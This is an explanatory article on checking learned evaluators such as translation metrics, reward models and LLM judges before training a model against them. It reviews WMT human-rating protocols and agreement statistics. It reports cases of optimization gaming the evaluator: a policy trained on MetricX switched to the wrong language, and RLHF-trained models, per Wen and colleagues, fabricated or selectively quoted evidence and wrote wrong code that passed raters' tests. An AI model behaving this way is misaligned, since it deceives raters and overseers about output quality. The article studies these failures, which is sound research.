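# Validating a learned evaluator before using it as an optimization target

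## What learned evaluators are and how they become training targets

A learned evaluator is a model built to score another model's output as people would. Researchers developed such evaluators to stand in for slow and costly human assessment, especially in machine translation, where they are called metrics. Developers now also use them to train a model, known as the policy, to produce outputs that score higher. Validating an evaluator for this use means checking before training whether higher scores will still mean better outputs.

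An example from translation shows why this is hard. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives two translations of an English sentence about USA Gymnastics and the US Olympic Committee sharing the goal of a safe sport. The first is fairly faithful but in Korean, when the task evidently called for Chinese. The second is in Chinese but includes an invented clause about athletes concentrating on training without safety worries. xCOMET scored the Korean version much higher, at 97.90 out of 100 compared with 81.06 for the Chinese. MetricX, whose scale runs from −25 up to a perfect 0, scored the two almost equally, at −2.36 for the Korean and −2.05 for the Chinese.

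The same group then trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an eight-billion-parameter multilingual model, with the MetricX score as its only reward. The share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. This happened even though, by the group's account, MetricX had agreed best with human ratings in the 2024 tests at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), the field's yearly competition.

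Scoring a few dozen good translations into the wrong language would probably have exposed the flaw before training. Comparing the evaluator's scores with human ratings on ordinary output was less likely to expose it, since competing translation systems presumably seldom answer in the wrong language. Flaws that nobody has thought of are harder to catch.

### Four kinds of evaluator

Evaluators differ in what they take as input, what they return, and what data their developers fit them to.

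| Evaluator | Input | Output | Source of its standard of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-based metric | Source text, translation, and a human translation of the same text (the reference) | A number | Human ratings of earlier translations |
| Quality estimation (QE) metric | Source text and translation only | A number | Human ratings of earlier translations |
| Reward model for a chat assistant | A prompt and a response | A number | Mostly human choices between two responses |
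| LLM judge | Written instructions, the source or prompt, the output, sometimes a reference | Text containing a score, sometimes with a list of errors | General language-model training, steered by a prompt |

COMET-22 and CometKiwi, two metrics common in the translation literature, differ in whether they use a reference. As Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues explain in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), COMET-22 turns the source, the translation and the reference into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and computes a score from them. CometKiwi does not use the reference, but its developers tuned it on the same human ratings. QE metrics of this kind are the natural choice for training because a developer can use any text without paying for a human translation of it. Liu and colleagues had to use a QE metric because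 they had texts in many languages but no translations of them.

Any evaluator becomes a reward model when its score is used to train another model, as happened with MetricX above. In practice, the term mostly refers to models built for that purpose from the start. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that a metric usually covers one aspect of quality under a published definition, whereas a reward model has to score many kinds of tasks and also judge matters such as whether the assistant was right to refuse a request. Whether a refusal is right depends on the policies of the company concerned. Gehrmann therefore doubts that a general benchmark can usefully compare reward models.

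An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to grade. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models, describes one called TransRubric. The judge gets the source text, the candidate translation, the instruction the translator had to follow and, where one exists, a reference. It lists each error with a type and a severity, then gives a score from 0 to 100. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) prompt OpenAI's gpt-5.4 for only a score on each segment (a stretch of text, from a sentence to a few paragraphs), without a list of errors or a justification.

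### Learning from ratings and from preferences

When people have rated each output with a number, training an evaluator is ordinary regression. The developer takes a pretrained language model, adds a layer that produces a single number, and adjusts the weights until that number is close to the human rating. The ratings can come in incompatible forms. Lavie and colleagues describe how MetricX-25's developers tuned a 12-billion-parameter model on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023, some of which were overall scores and others penalties added up from marked errors. They trained in two stages, rescaled the overall scores to match the penalties, and labeled each input with the form of its rating.

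Reward models for assistants more often learn from comparisons. Annotators see two responses to one prompt and pick the better. To get from such choices to a score, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and treats each choice as a noisy contest between two hidden strengths. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of response *y* to prompt *x*, the probability that a person prefers response *A* to response *B* is

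$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts *r* to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt changes none of the probabilities, so the comparisons alone do not establish that a response scoring 4 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 2 on another. The comparisons also constrain scores only for responses like those that people compared, and scores for any other responses are extrapolations. This second limit applies equally to metrics that learn from ratings, and it largely explains the Korean translation.

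An LLM judge may not be fitted to human ratings, but the ratings usually influence it in some other way. Garland and Berger used them to select a judge without changing its weights. They tried many prompts and several models on translations from earlier WMT rounds, and kept the combinations whose scores best separated the translations that humans had found free of errors from the rest. Among candidates that did about equally well, they took the cheapest.

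### From reporting to reinforcement learning

The same score can do very different amounts of work. What matters is how far it determines which outputs the policy ends up producing.

Reporting scores applies the least optimization pressure, because the outputs exist before anyone scores them. A developer scores finished systems on a test set and publishes the averages. Even so, a team that keeps whichever version scores higher is selecting on the score. *Hy-MT3* presents TransRubric as the team's primary metric, intended both to measure progress and to guide development.

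A developer can also use the score to filter training data, discarding examples below a threshold and training on the rest. The evaluator's mistakes then affect what the policy imitates, but the damage is limited because a filter can only keep or drop existing examples.

With best-of-*n*, or reranking, the policy produces *n* outputs for each input and the user receives the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change. If the evaluator overrates a defect that appears in one of every 32 outputs (about 3%), the user will often receive an output with that defect when *n* is 32. A related method, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, selects the output that a metric rates most similar, on average, to the other samples. Developers can also train the model on the selected outputs. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence, selected the highest-scoring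 one under a repaired version of their reward, and trained the model to imitate those translations.

Preference optimization also uses the low-scoring outputs. The evaluator scores several outputs for the same input, the developer pairs a high-scoring one with a low-scoring one, and training makes the high-scoring output more probable relative to the other. The best-known method, direct preference optimization, replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with a term computed from the policy's probabilities, so it needs no separate reward model during training. If the developer collects the pairs only once, at the start, the policy can exploit only the evaluator errors that those pairs contain.

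Reinforcement learning removes that restriction. The policy writes outputs, the evaluator scores them, an algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever scored well, and the cycle repeats with the updated policy. Liu and colleagues sampled eight translations per sentence and compared each score with the group's average. A translation that scores above the average becomes more likely next time, whether it scored well because it was accurate or because the evaluator has a flaw. After enough rounds, the policy may be writing things that nobody ever rated.

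To limit this drift, developers usually subtract a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Take the outputs that the trained policy produces. For each, divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy, and take the logarithm. The average of these logarithms is the KL divergence. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the trained one comes to favour outputs that the original would rarely have written. Training then aims for the policy π that maximizes

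$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

where β sets the price of moving away. A high β keeps the policy close to its starting point and gives up some of the possible gain. A low one lets it go where the score leads. In the run that ended with 92% of outputs in the wrong language, Liu and colleagues had such a penalty in place, with β at 0.01.

The order of these uses is a rule of thumb, because best-of-*n* with a very large *n* can optimize harder against an evaluator than a short reinforcement-learning run under a heavy penalty.

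### Goodhart's law and two separate questions

Goodhart's law, in Gehrmann's wording, is that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. This warning is sound, but it does not predict how much optimization an evaluator can withstand before it becomes unreliable, which errors will appear, or whether one evaluator will stay reliable longer than another.

Whether an evaluator measures well is a separate question from whether it still measures well once something is optimized against it. Researchers can answer the first question by collecting outputs from a range of systems, having people rate them, and checking whether the evaluator's scores agree with the ratings. To answer the second, they need outputs produced by optimizing against the evaluator, or at least good imitations of them. MetricX ranked first in its year on the first test but failed the second badly.

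Before the 2025 human ratings were in, the organisers of the WMT competition published a provisional ranking of translation systems based on automatic metrics, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). They warned that it might favour systems that rerank their outputs with a quality estimation (QE) metric or use minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. A system that picks its outputs with a metric will score well on that metric and probably on closely related ones. This is one reason the official ranking rests on human evaluation.

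### From BLEU to reward models

BLEU, the early standard metric for machine translation, dates from 2002 and involves no learning. It counts how many short word sequences in the output also occur in the reference, and penalizes outputs that are too short. The workshops that grew into WMT used BLEU as their only automatic metric in 2005 and 2006, but the 2006 results suggested that it systematically underrated systems built on hand-written rules. The next year, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) checked eleven metrics against human judgments in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*. More than 100 people spent 330 hours producing the judgments, which numbered over 81,000. Similar tests have taken place every year since. WMT (2026) announced a round covering 21 language pairs and again invited outsiders to submit examples designed to make the evaluators fail.

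Training on metrics began in earnest in the mid-2010s. According to Gehrmann, developers had trained text generators to predict the next word of a reference text but graded them with metrics such as BLEU, so it seemed sensible to train on the grade directly. The generators learned to produce disfluent text that scored well. Gehrmann credits later metrics, which compare meaning rather than wording, with greatly reducing this behaviour. BLEURT, one of the early learned metrics, seems to have been tested and then optimized against, which is the proper order. It was introduced in 2020, the same year as COMET, and was included in that year's WMT test before other researchers tried it as a reward in 2021. *Mending the Holes* suggests that some of the progress was a change in the type of error, since the faulty Korean translation it reports is perfectly fluent.

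Reward models came from work on game playing and robotics, for which Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017. Their method learned a reward from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues applied RLHF to summarization in 2020, and OpenAI used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT, the forerunner to ChatGPT. Gehrmann finds that research on metrics and research on reward models have developed largely separately, and notes that the InstructGPT paper contains no evaluation of its reward model. By 2022, translation researchers had been testing metrics for fifteen years.

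LLM judges have since overtaken most of the older metrics in those tests. In the 2025 round, Lavie and colleagues found that they led at telling which of two systems was better overall but trailed simple measures of text similarity at grading single segments. A year later they led at both. *Hy-MT3* reproduces the WMT26 results, in which the best official entry, a judge running on Gemini 3.6 Flash, had an average agreement with human ratings of 0.830, where 1 is perfect. TransRubric, on the same underlying model, reached 0.832. COMET-22 scored 0.736, slightly less than chrF, a 2015 measure that counts matching character sequences. CometKiwi, a QE metric of the type translation researchers have used as a reward, scored 0.575.

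## The human ratings an evaluator is checked against

The agreement scores that WMT publishes depend on the human ratings as much as on the evaluators. Raters work under particular instructions and time limits, and an evaluator that imitates their ratings faithfully also misses whatever they overlook.

### How raters score a translation

In direct assessment, the simplest protocol, a rater compares a translation with the source text or a reference and scores it from 0 to 100. WMT made this its official human rating in 2017. Some raters are harsher than others, so the organisers also published standardized scores, which show how far each rating is from that rater's own average.

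Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator marks each error in the text and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. The rater doesn't choose the score, which a formula calculates by adding up penalties for the errors. WMT uses a version that Freitag, Foster and colleagues set out in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). The penalty is 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. The group tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best combined stable rankings with visible differences between systems. The weight is a convention for ranking systems and is little guide to how much more a major error harms a reader than a minor one.

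Error span annotation (ESA) is a cheaper compromise. Raters mark errors as minor or major without sorting them into categories, then score the segment from 0 to 100, where 0 means broken, 33 flawed, 66 good and 100 perfect. In 2025, WMT used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for the other two.

Lavie and colleagues illustrate the scoring with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian"), mistranslated as "I don't speak Spanish!" An MQM rater might mark "Spanish" as a major mistranslation (5 points), "I" as a minor one (1 point) and the exclamation mark as a minor punctuation error (0.1 points), for a total of 6.1. A stricter rater who marked "I" as a major error would arrive at 10.1. An ESA rater would mark the same words and then pick a score, in this example 25, which is a little worse than "flawed". Another ESA rater could mark the same errors and pick 10.

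For 2026, WMT switched to contrastive ESA, in which a rater sees several translations of the same document side by side and scores each one. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested the protocol on English–Japanese translations in *Contrastive ESA*. They also limited scores to steps of five points and described what each band means. A score of 45 to 60, for instance, is for a text that conveys the main ideas but needs substantial revision. With only one translation on the screen, the new scale and instructions reduced the average gap between two raters from 15.9 points to 13.4. In a larger trial with different raters, showing three translations instead of one reduced the gap from 20.0 to 17.0 and the time per segment from 78 seconds to 54. However, a translation's score shifts very slightly when a stronger one is on the same screen.

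*In the Blind* (2026) reports that 383 annotators took part in that year's WMT evaluation and marked 561,481 errors, about half of them major.

### Experts and crowds

WMT has not always been able to afford professional raters. In 2020, crowd workers rated the translations into English by comparing them with a reference, and a mix of researchers and translators rated the translations out of English. Freitag and colleagues had professionals re-rate much of the same material. They used ten sets of translations, some human and the rest machine, for each of two language pairs, English–German and Chinese–English. Six translators per pair marked errors with the whole document in view, and three of them rated each segment.

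The professionals ranked the translations very differently from WMT's raters. Linguists had made one of the German translations by rewording an existing human translation as freely as they could. WMT's raters had placed it last of ten, but the professionals placed it third, behind the two other human translations and ahead of every machine translation. In Chinese–English, WMT's raters had scored only one of the two human translations and placed it last of nine, whereas the professionals placed both at the top.

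To test whether the difference came from the protocol rather than the people, Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals rate translations on a plain scale from 0 to 6. The professionals again ranked every human translation above the machine translations, and their ranking of systems largely matched the MQM one. The crowd workers ranked the freely reworded German translation fifth and one of the human English translations seventh. Expertise therefore seems to have mattered more than the form of the rating, although the professional scores also had the advantage of averaging three ratings per segment, while the crowd scores used one.

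These results undermined a 2018 claim by researchers that machine translation of Chinese news into English had reached human parity. They based the claim on raters who saw no significant difference between their system's output and a professional's translation. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that those raters were bilingual crowd workers, and that the studies that had justified using crowd workers dated from a time when systems were much weaker.

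Earlier conclusions about metrics were also in doubt. For English–German, metrics' scores for whole systems had an average correlation of 0.54 with WMT's human ratings and 0.88 with the professional ones. For Chinese–English, simple baselines such as BLEU and chrF had a higher rank correlation with the crowd ratings than the average metric did (0.51 against 0.31), but a lower one with the professional ratings (0.34 against 0.44). The Chinese–English figures are rough because there were only eight machine systems to rank, but anyone relying on the crowd ratings would have wrongly concluded that newer metrics were worse than the simple baselines. Almost every metric agreed with the professional ratings more closely than WMT's own human ratings did.

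When Freitag and colleagues added the human translations to the English–German systems, the average rank correlation between the metrics' scores and the professionals' ratings fell from 0.64 to 0.12. The metrics could order machine translations by quality but mostly failed to rank the better human translations above them. A developer who trains a translation model on such a metric is trying to raise the model's output to human quality, the range in which these metrics were unreliable.

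### Rater noise and the human ceiling

Professionals disagree with each other too. In the Chinese–English data, the harshest professional gave an average penalty of 6.27 points and the most lenient gave 3.50, while the best and worst machine systems were only 0.82 points apart. The system ranking still held because each rater scored all ten systems on the documents they received, so a rater's harshness affected every system alike. A single translation's score, however, depends a good deal on who gave it.

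Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, measured agreement between raters by giving all the raters for a language pair a shared set of items. The correlation between raters ranged from 0.17 for English–Maasai to 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic. It was only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese, although the raters for both languages were professional translators or linguists with experience of judging machine output. This is probably partly because the better systems' translations had few flaws except small ones, on which raters agree least.

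Raters agreed almost perfectly on Egyptian Arabic because many of the translations were in the wrong variety of Arabic. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, estimate that 60% were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, and raters followed instructions to give such translations a zero. Agreement about a defect this obvious is weak evidence of how well raters judge finer differences.

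Researchers often treat the agreement between two raters as a ceiling that no evaluator can pass. The true ceiling is higher. Suppose that each rating is the sum of the translation's real quality *q* and an independent error *e*. Then the correlation ρ between two raters, and the correlation between real quality and one rater's scores, are

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}, \qquad \mathrm{corr}(q,\, q+e) = \sqrt{\rho}$$

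For English–Japanese, where ρ is 0.28, a perfect evaluator would correlate at about 0.53 with a single rater. An evaluator that reached 0.40 would exceed the 0.28 correlation between human raters, yet its correlation with real quality would be only about 0.76. Averaging several raters' scores reduces the error and raises the correlation a perfect evaluator would reach, which makes the test more demanding.

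The formula assumes that raters err independently. If they share a bias, such as the crowd workers' apparent preference for literal translations, the formula counts that bias as quality. An evaluator that has learned the same bias then looks more accurate than it is, and adding more raters of the same kind does not help.

WMT had collected two sets of ESA ratings for the 2025 tests, so Lavie and colleagues could compare evaluators directly with a person. They used one set as the gold standard and treated the other as if it came from a competing metric. On locating errors, the second annotator scored 47% on average and the best evaluator 13%, on a measure (F1) that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. But results varied widely between languages, and in some of them "human level" was a very weak standard. For English–Japanese, the second annotator scored 12% on locating errors and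 the best evaluator 10%. On spotting disastrous translations, the second annotator scored 98% in Egyptian Arabic, against 84% for the best evaluators, but only 46% in Icelandic, against 54% for GPT-4.1.

### Why beating the average rater is not enough

*Hy-MT3* compares Tencent's judge, TransRubric, with ten professional annotators who had majored in English. Each annotator scored 651 translations between Chinese and English once, three for each of 217 texts, and the judge scored each translation ten times. Translation experts then revised the annotators' scores and averaged the revised scores to produce a gold standard. The paper measures how often a rater agreed with the gold standard on which of two translations of the same text was better.

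TransRubric matched the gold standard on 59.9% of the pairs, against an average of 54.7% for the annotators. It beat seven of them and trailed the other three by margins too small to mean much with 651 pairs. The comparison may favour the annotators, a limitation noted in the report, because their own scores went into the gold standard. Even so, the average annotator was barely better than guessing, which would be right about half the time. The result shows that TransRubric is a reasonable replacement for one annotator, but not whether either can tell good translations from bad ones reliably enough to train on.

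The report also presents the judge as far more stable than the human raters. The ten human scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 for ten runs of the judge. But this compares ten different people with one judge repeating itself. It would be fairer to have the same person score a translation twice, since people agree with themselves much more than with each other. In the smaller of the *Contrastive ESA* trials, scores from two raters using standard ESA differed by 15.9 points on average, while two scores from the same rater differed by only 5.9. A consistent judge can also be inaccurate, because it may make the same mistake every time.

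An evaluator can most easily exceed human agreement where the human ratings are poor. Almaghout and colleagues compared four language models with human raters, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. On their own test set of 70 language pairs, three of the four models agreed with people better than people agreed with each other on the pairs that did not include English, where human agreement was lowest. Nearly all the results, human and machine, fell below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, though Almaghout and colleagues note that this threshold may be unrealistic for such a subjective task. They therefore warn against treating higher-than-human agreement as a sign that a model can replace human raters.

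The models can still help find bad ratings. For English–Hindi and English–Thai, two rounds of human rating agreed no better than chance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with one round much more than with the other. That suggests something went wrong in one of the rounds.

For Egyptian Arabic, all four models gave high scores to accurate translations into the wrong variety of Arabic, despite instructions to score them zero. Their agreement with the human raters was negative. An average over many languages could hide this failure, and training a policy on such a judge would not steer it toward writing Egyptian Arabic.

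### Preference labels

The comparisons that train most reward models for chat assistants provide much less information, since the rater only chooses a response, without marking errors or giving a reason. Freitag and colleagues thought that having translators mark errors helped keep them from penalizing a translation just for not being literal, a safeguard these comparisons lack.

The raters may be trained contractors or members of the public. On the public site Chatbot Arena, users ask their own questions and vote for one of two answers. The votes are used to rank models and to train reward models. Users often don't know the answers to their own questions, so they may have to judge by how convincing a response seems.

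Contractors also disagree often. The InstructGPT paper reported that OpenAI's trained labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Two people would agree at about that rate if all comparisons were equally difficult and each person independently picked the better response 84% of the time. A reward model that always picked the better response would then still appear wrong on 16% of the labels. Some disagreement also reflects differences in taste, in which case there may be no single better response.

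Random disagreement among raters limits how precisely developers can test a reward model, but raters' shared preferences for surface features do more damage because a policy can exploit them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that people overlook subtle errors and tend to approve flawed responses that are assertive, flattering or long. It also cites an experiment in which researchers fitted a reward model to votes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and used it to train a language model. The language model learned to write longer and worse answers.

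### When training misleads the raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether people notice when a policy learns to exploit an evaluator's weaknesses, as a developer might hope. They chose tasks with known answers so they could measure separately how often a model was right and how often people believed it was.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The correct answers came from panels of three to five people who worked without a time limit. Wen and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, once with a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and once with another fitted to human judgments of similar arguments. They then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct.

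The second task was programming. The researchers had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they based the reward on how people check programs. In a pilot, raters had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own. The training reward was therefore whether a program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of them, 34 on average. Ten computer science and engineering students then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote.

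This programming reward was a good evaluator by the usual standard. It correlated with the human judgments at 0.59, almost as well as different people's judgments correlated with each other (0.63) and better than actual correctness correlated with the human judgments (0.49).

In all three runs, training increased the share of outputs that people approved but hardly changed the share that were correct.

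| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

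The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the raters were judging failures on the same problems each time. The 58.5% error rate is worse than chance. The raters did not know which model produced each output, and they earned more for correct decisions.

The raters' feedback suggested how the models had misled them. On the reading task, the trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence and built consistent arguments for false answers. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the raters' tests despite being wrong.

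The effect may not be the same size in other settings. The models were small, three minutes is very little time for a passage of that length, and two simple tests are a weak reward for programming. The answers in the reading task also included arguments for their own correctness, which translations do not. The closest equivalent in translation is probably fluent text with a subtle error. Freitag and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that crowd workers accept such text more readily than professionals do.

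The experiment still casts doubt on the most natural check on a trained model, which is to collect fresh human ratings under the same conditions as before. In all three runs, that check would have shown an improvement. Wen and colleagues could tell there was almost no improvement only because they had a full set of program tests and answers from people with unlimited time.

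## Measuring agreement on whole systems and on single outputs

Suppose 20 translation systems have each translated the same 1,000 segments, and human raters and an evaluator have both scored every translation. At system level, a researcher averages each system's scores and checks whether the evaluator's averages rank the systems in the same order as the human averages. At segment level, the researcher takes one segment at a time and checks whether the evaluator ranks its 20 translations in the same order as the raters did. An evaluator that does well at one level may not do well at the other, and even within one level, the choice of statistic can change which evaluator looks best.

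### Comparing whole systems

From 2014, WMT measured system-level agreement with the Pearson correlation, which shows how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. If *h*ᵢ is the average human score of system *i* and *m*ᵢ its average score from the evaluator, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2 \, \sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}}$$

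where the bars mark averages over all systems. A value of 1 means a perfect rising line, 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means a perfect falling line. WMT had previously correlated only the rank orders, but that penalized an evaluator harshly for swapping two systems of nearly equal quality.

A system's influence on the Pearson correlation grows with its distance from the average, so one terrible system can outweigh all the others. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that this had badly distorted WMT's results. Two of the 22 systems that translated English into German in 2019 were outliers. YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation directly with its source, correlated with human ratings at 0.92 across all 22 systems but at −0.01 without the outliers. It had given an exceptionally bad system a low score, but its scores for the other systems were unrelated to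 their quality. Removing the outliers also lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.97 to 0.81 and that of the learned metric ESIM from 0.99 to 0.93, so the outliers had hidden most of the gap between those two metrics.

An outlier can also make a metric look worse than it is. For English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave one poor system a very high score, which lowered the metric's correlation from 0.13 to −0.77. Mathur and colleagues therefore recommend looking for outliers in the human scores alone. If a system's human scores are ordinary but its metric score is very high, that is evidence of an error in the metric, and removing the system would hide the error.

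The correlation is also unstable with few systems. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 on the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 on the top four. WMT's organisers had reported that metrics became unreliable among the best systems, but Mathur and colleagues concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to tell whether this was true.

Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, proposed a simpler statistic, pairwise accuracy. It is the share of system pairs for which the evaluator and the human raters agree on which system is better:

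$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs on which the two score differences have the same sign}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Developers usually want to know whether a new version of a system beats the old one, so a useful measure is how often a metric and human raters pick the same winner from a pair of systems. This measure ignores the size of the differences, so results from many languages can be pooled. A group at Microsoft had 2.3 million human ratings of 4,380 systems. On the 3,344 pairs that every metric could score, COMET agreed with the raters 83.4% of the time and BLEU 74.6%. A version of COMET that used no reference translation agreed 83.2% of the time.

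Those percentages depend heavily on how far apart the systems are in quality. For nearly half the pairs, the human ratings showed no statistically significant difference (*p* < 0.05). On the other 1,717 pairs, COMET agreed with the raters 96.5% of the time and BLEU 88.2%. These figures imply agreement of about 70% for COMET and 60% for BLEU on the pairs without a significant difference. Some of the disagreements on those pairs will have been the raters' mistakes, but COMET stayed slightly below 100% even on the pairs that the raters separated most clearly.

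WMT used pairwise accuracy from 2021 to 2023. Its weakness is that a pair the raters could barely separate counts as much as one they separated easily. Since 2024, WMT has used soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which Brian Thompson and colleagues introduced that year. It replaces the yes-or-no comparison with *p*-values. To compute one, a program takes two systems' scores on the same segments, swaps the two scores on a random selection of segments, and recalculates the difference in averages. It does this 1,000 times. The *p*-value is the share of these shuffles in which the first system's lead is at least as large as its real one. A value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, a value near 1 that the second is, and a value near 0.5 that the scores do not separate them. With one *p*-value from the human scores and one from the metric's scores for each pair in the set *P*, the formula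 is

$$\text{SPA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(i,j) \in P} \left( 1 - \left| p^{\text{human}}_{ij} - p^{\text{metric}}_{ij} \right| \right)$$

If the human *p*-values for the three pairs among three systems are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.40, and the metric's are 0.03, 0.30 and 0.55, the pairs contribute 0.98, 0.72 and 0.85, for an SPA of 0.85. Plain pairwise accuracy is only 2/3, because the metric ranks the last pair in the opposite order from the human scores. SPA deducts only 0.15 for that pair, since neither set of scores separates the two systems. The largest deduction, 0.28, is for the middle pair, where the metric agrees with the human ranking but separates the systems much less clearly.

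SPA also penalizes an evaluator for being more certain than the raters. If the human *p*-value is 0.40 only because people rated few segments, an evaluator that correctly finds a clear difference, with a *p*-value of 0.01, scores 0.61 for that pair. A high SPA therefore means that an evaluator would have led to the same conclusions as one particular human evaluation, including its uncertainty.

In practice the two statistics give similar results. When Lavie and colleagues recalculated the 2025 results with plain accuracy, hardly any evaluator's score moved by more than 0.03. The main benefit of SPA was finer resolution, since it divided the evaluators into 20 significantly different groups, while plain accuracy produced only 10.

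### Comparing translations of the same source

Some texts are harder to translate than others. If a segment-level test compares translations of different texts, an evaluator can do well by giving low scores to every translation of a hard text, even if it can't tell a good translation from a bad one. In 2024, Stefano Perrella and colleagues introduced "sentinel" metrics to detect such problems. Developers train a sentinel on human ratings, like other learned metrics, but withhold information it would need to judge a translation. Sentinel-src receives only the source text, and sentinel-cand receives only the translation. If a sentinel does well on a test, an evaluator can pass that test without comparing the translation with the source.

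Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, applied several segment-level statistics to 26 metrics, using the English–German translations from WMT 2024. One statistic was a single Pearson correlation over all the translations of all the texts. Sentinel-src, a model that never saw a translation, came 13th on this statistic with 0.262. CometKiwi, which developers have used as a reward, scored lower, at 0.229. When they compared only translations of the same text, sentinel-src dropped to zero, because it gives all of them the same score. WMT's official segment-level results use only comparisons within one source text.

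The traditional statistic for such comparisons is Kendall's tau. For every pair of translations of the same text, the researcher checks whether the evaluator and the rater put them in the same order. With *C* pairs in the same order and *D* in the opposite order,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

This version leaves out ties, which are common in human ratings. Under MQM, any two translations without errors have the same score. Most learned metrics output long decimals, so they almost never produce an exact tie and would get no credit for giving nearly equal scores to two equally good translations.

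In 2023, Daniel Deutsch, George Foster and Markus Freitag proposed counting a correctly predicted tie as a success. Their statistic, tie-calibrated accuracy, is the share of all translation pairs for which the evaluator correctly predicts whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are tied. To make this fair to metrics with continuous scores, they treat any score difference below a threshold as a tie, and choose the threshold that gives each metric its highest accuracy.

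On the 2024 English–German data, sentinel-src had a tie-calibrated accuracy of 0.429. Because it predicts only ties, the raters must have tied about 43% of the pairs. BLEU and chrF both scored 0.431, barely better by this measure than calling every pair a tie. In 2025, when most raters used the finer 0-to-100 scale, sentinel-src averaged 0.193. The minimum score to expect from an uninformative evaluator therefore depends on the rating protocol, so an accuracy of 0.5 that is poor one year can be fair the next.

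A more serious problem is that Sentinel-cand came sixth of 26 on tie-calibrated accuracy, ahead of COMET-22, although it had no information about what the source text meant. Dilanni and Deutsch suspect that it mainly detects errors of fluency and style. These errors are often minor, but a minor error can decide which of two close translations ranks higher. Tie-calibrated accuracy gives a metric as much credit for ranking such a pair correctly as for detecting a mistranslation that ruins the text.

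Their alternative, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), takes the size of the difference into account. For each pair of translations of the same text, let Δ*h* be the difference between their human scores and Δ*m* the difference between their scores from the evaluator. PDP is the Pearson correlation between these differences, pooled over all the source texts. Each pair enters twice, once in each order, so the differences average zero and the formula reduces to

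$$\text{PDP} = \frac{\sum \Delta h \, \Delta m}{\sqrt{\sum (\Delta h)^2 \, \sum (\Delta m)^2}}$$

Suppose raters give three translations of a text 90, 85 and 20. Evaluator A gives them 80, 85 and 20, and evaluator B gives them 90, 20 and 30. Each evaluator orders two of the three pairs correctly, but A swaps the two good translations, while B scores a good translation below the terrible one. PDP is 0.99 for A and 0.44 for B.

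The table shows how much the choice of statistic matters on the 2024 data. The column for separate correlations gives the Pearson correlation for each source text, averaged across texts.

| Metric | One correlation over all texts | Separate correlation for each text | Tie-calibrated accuracy | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
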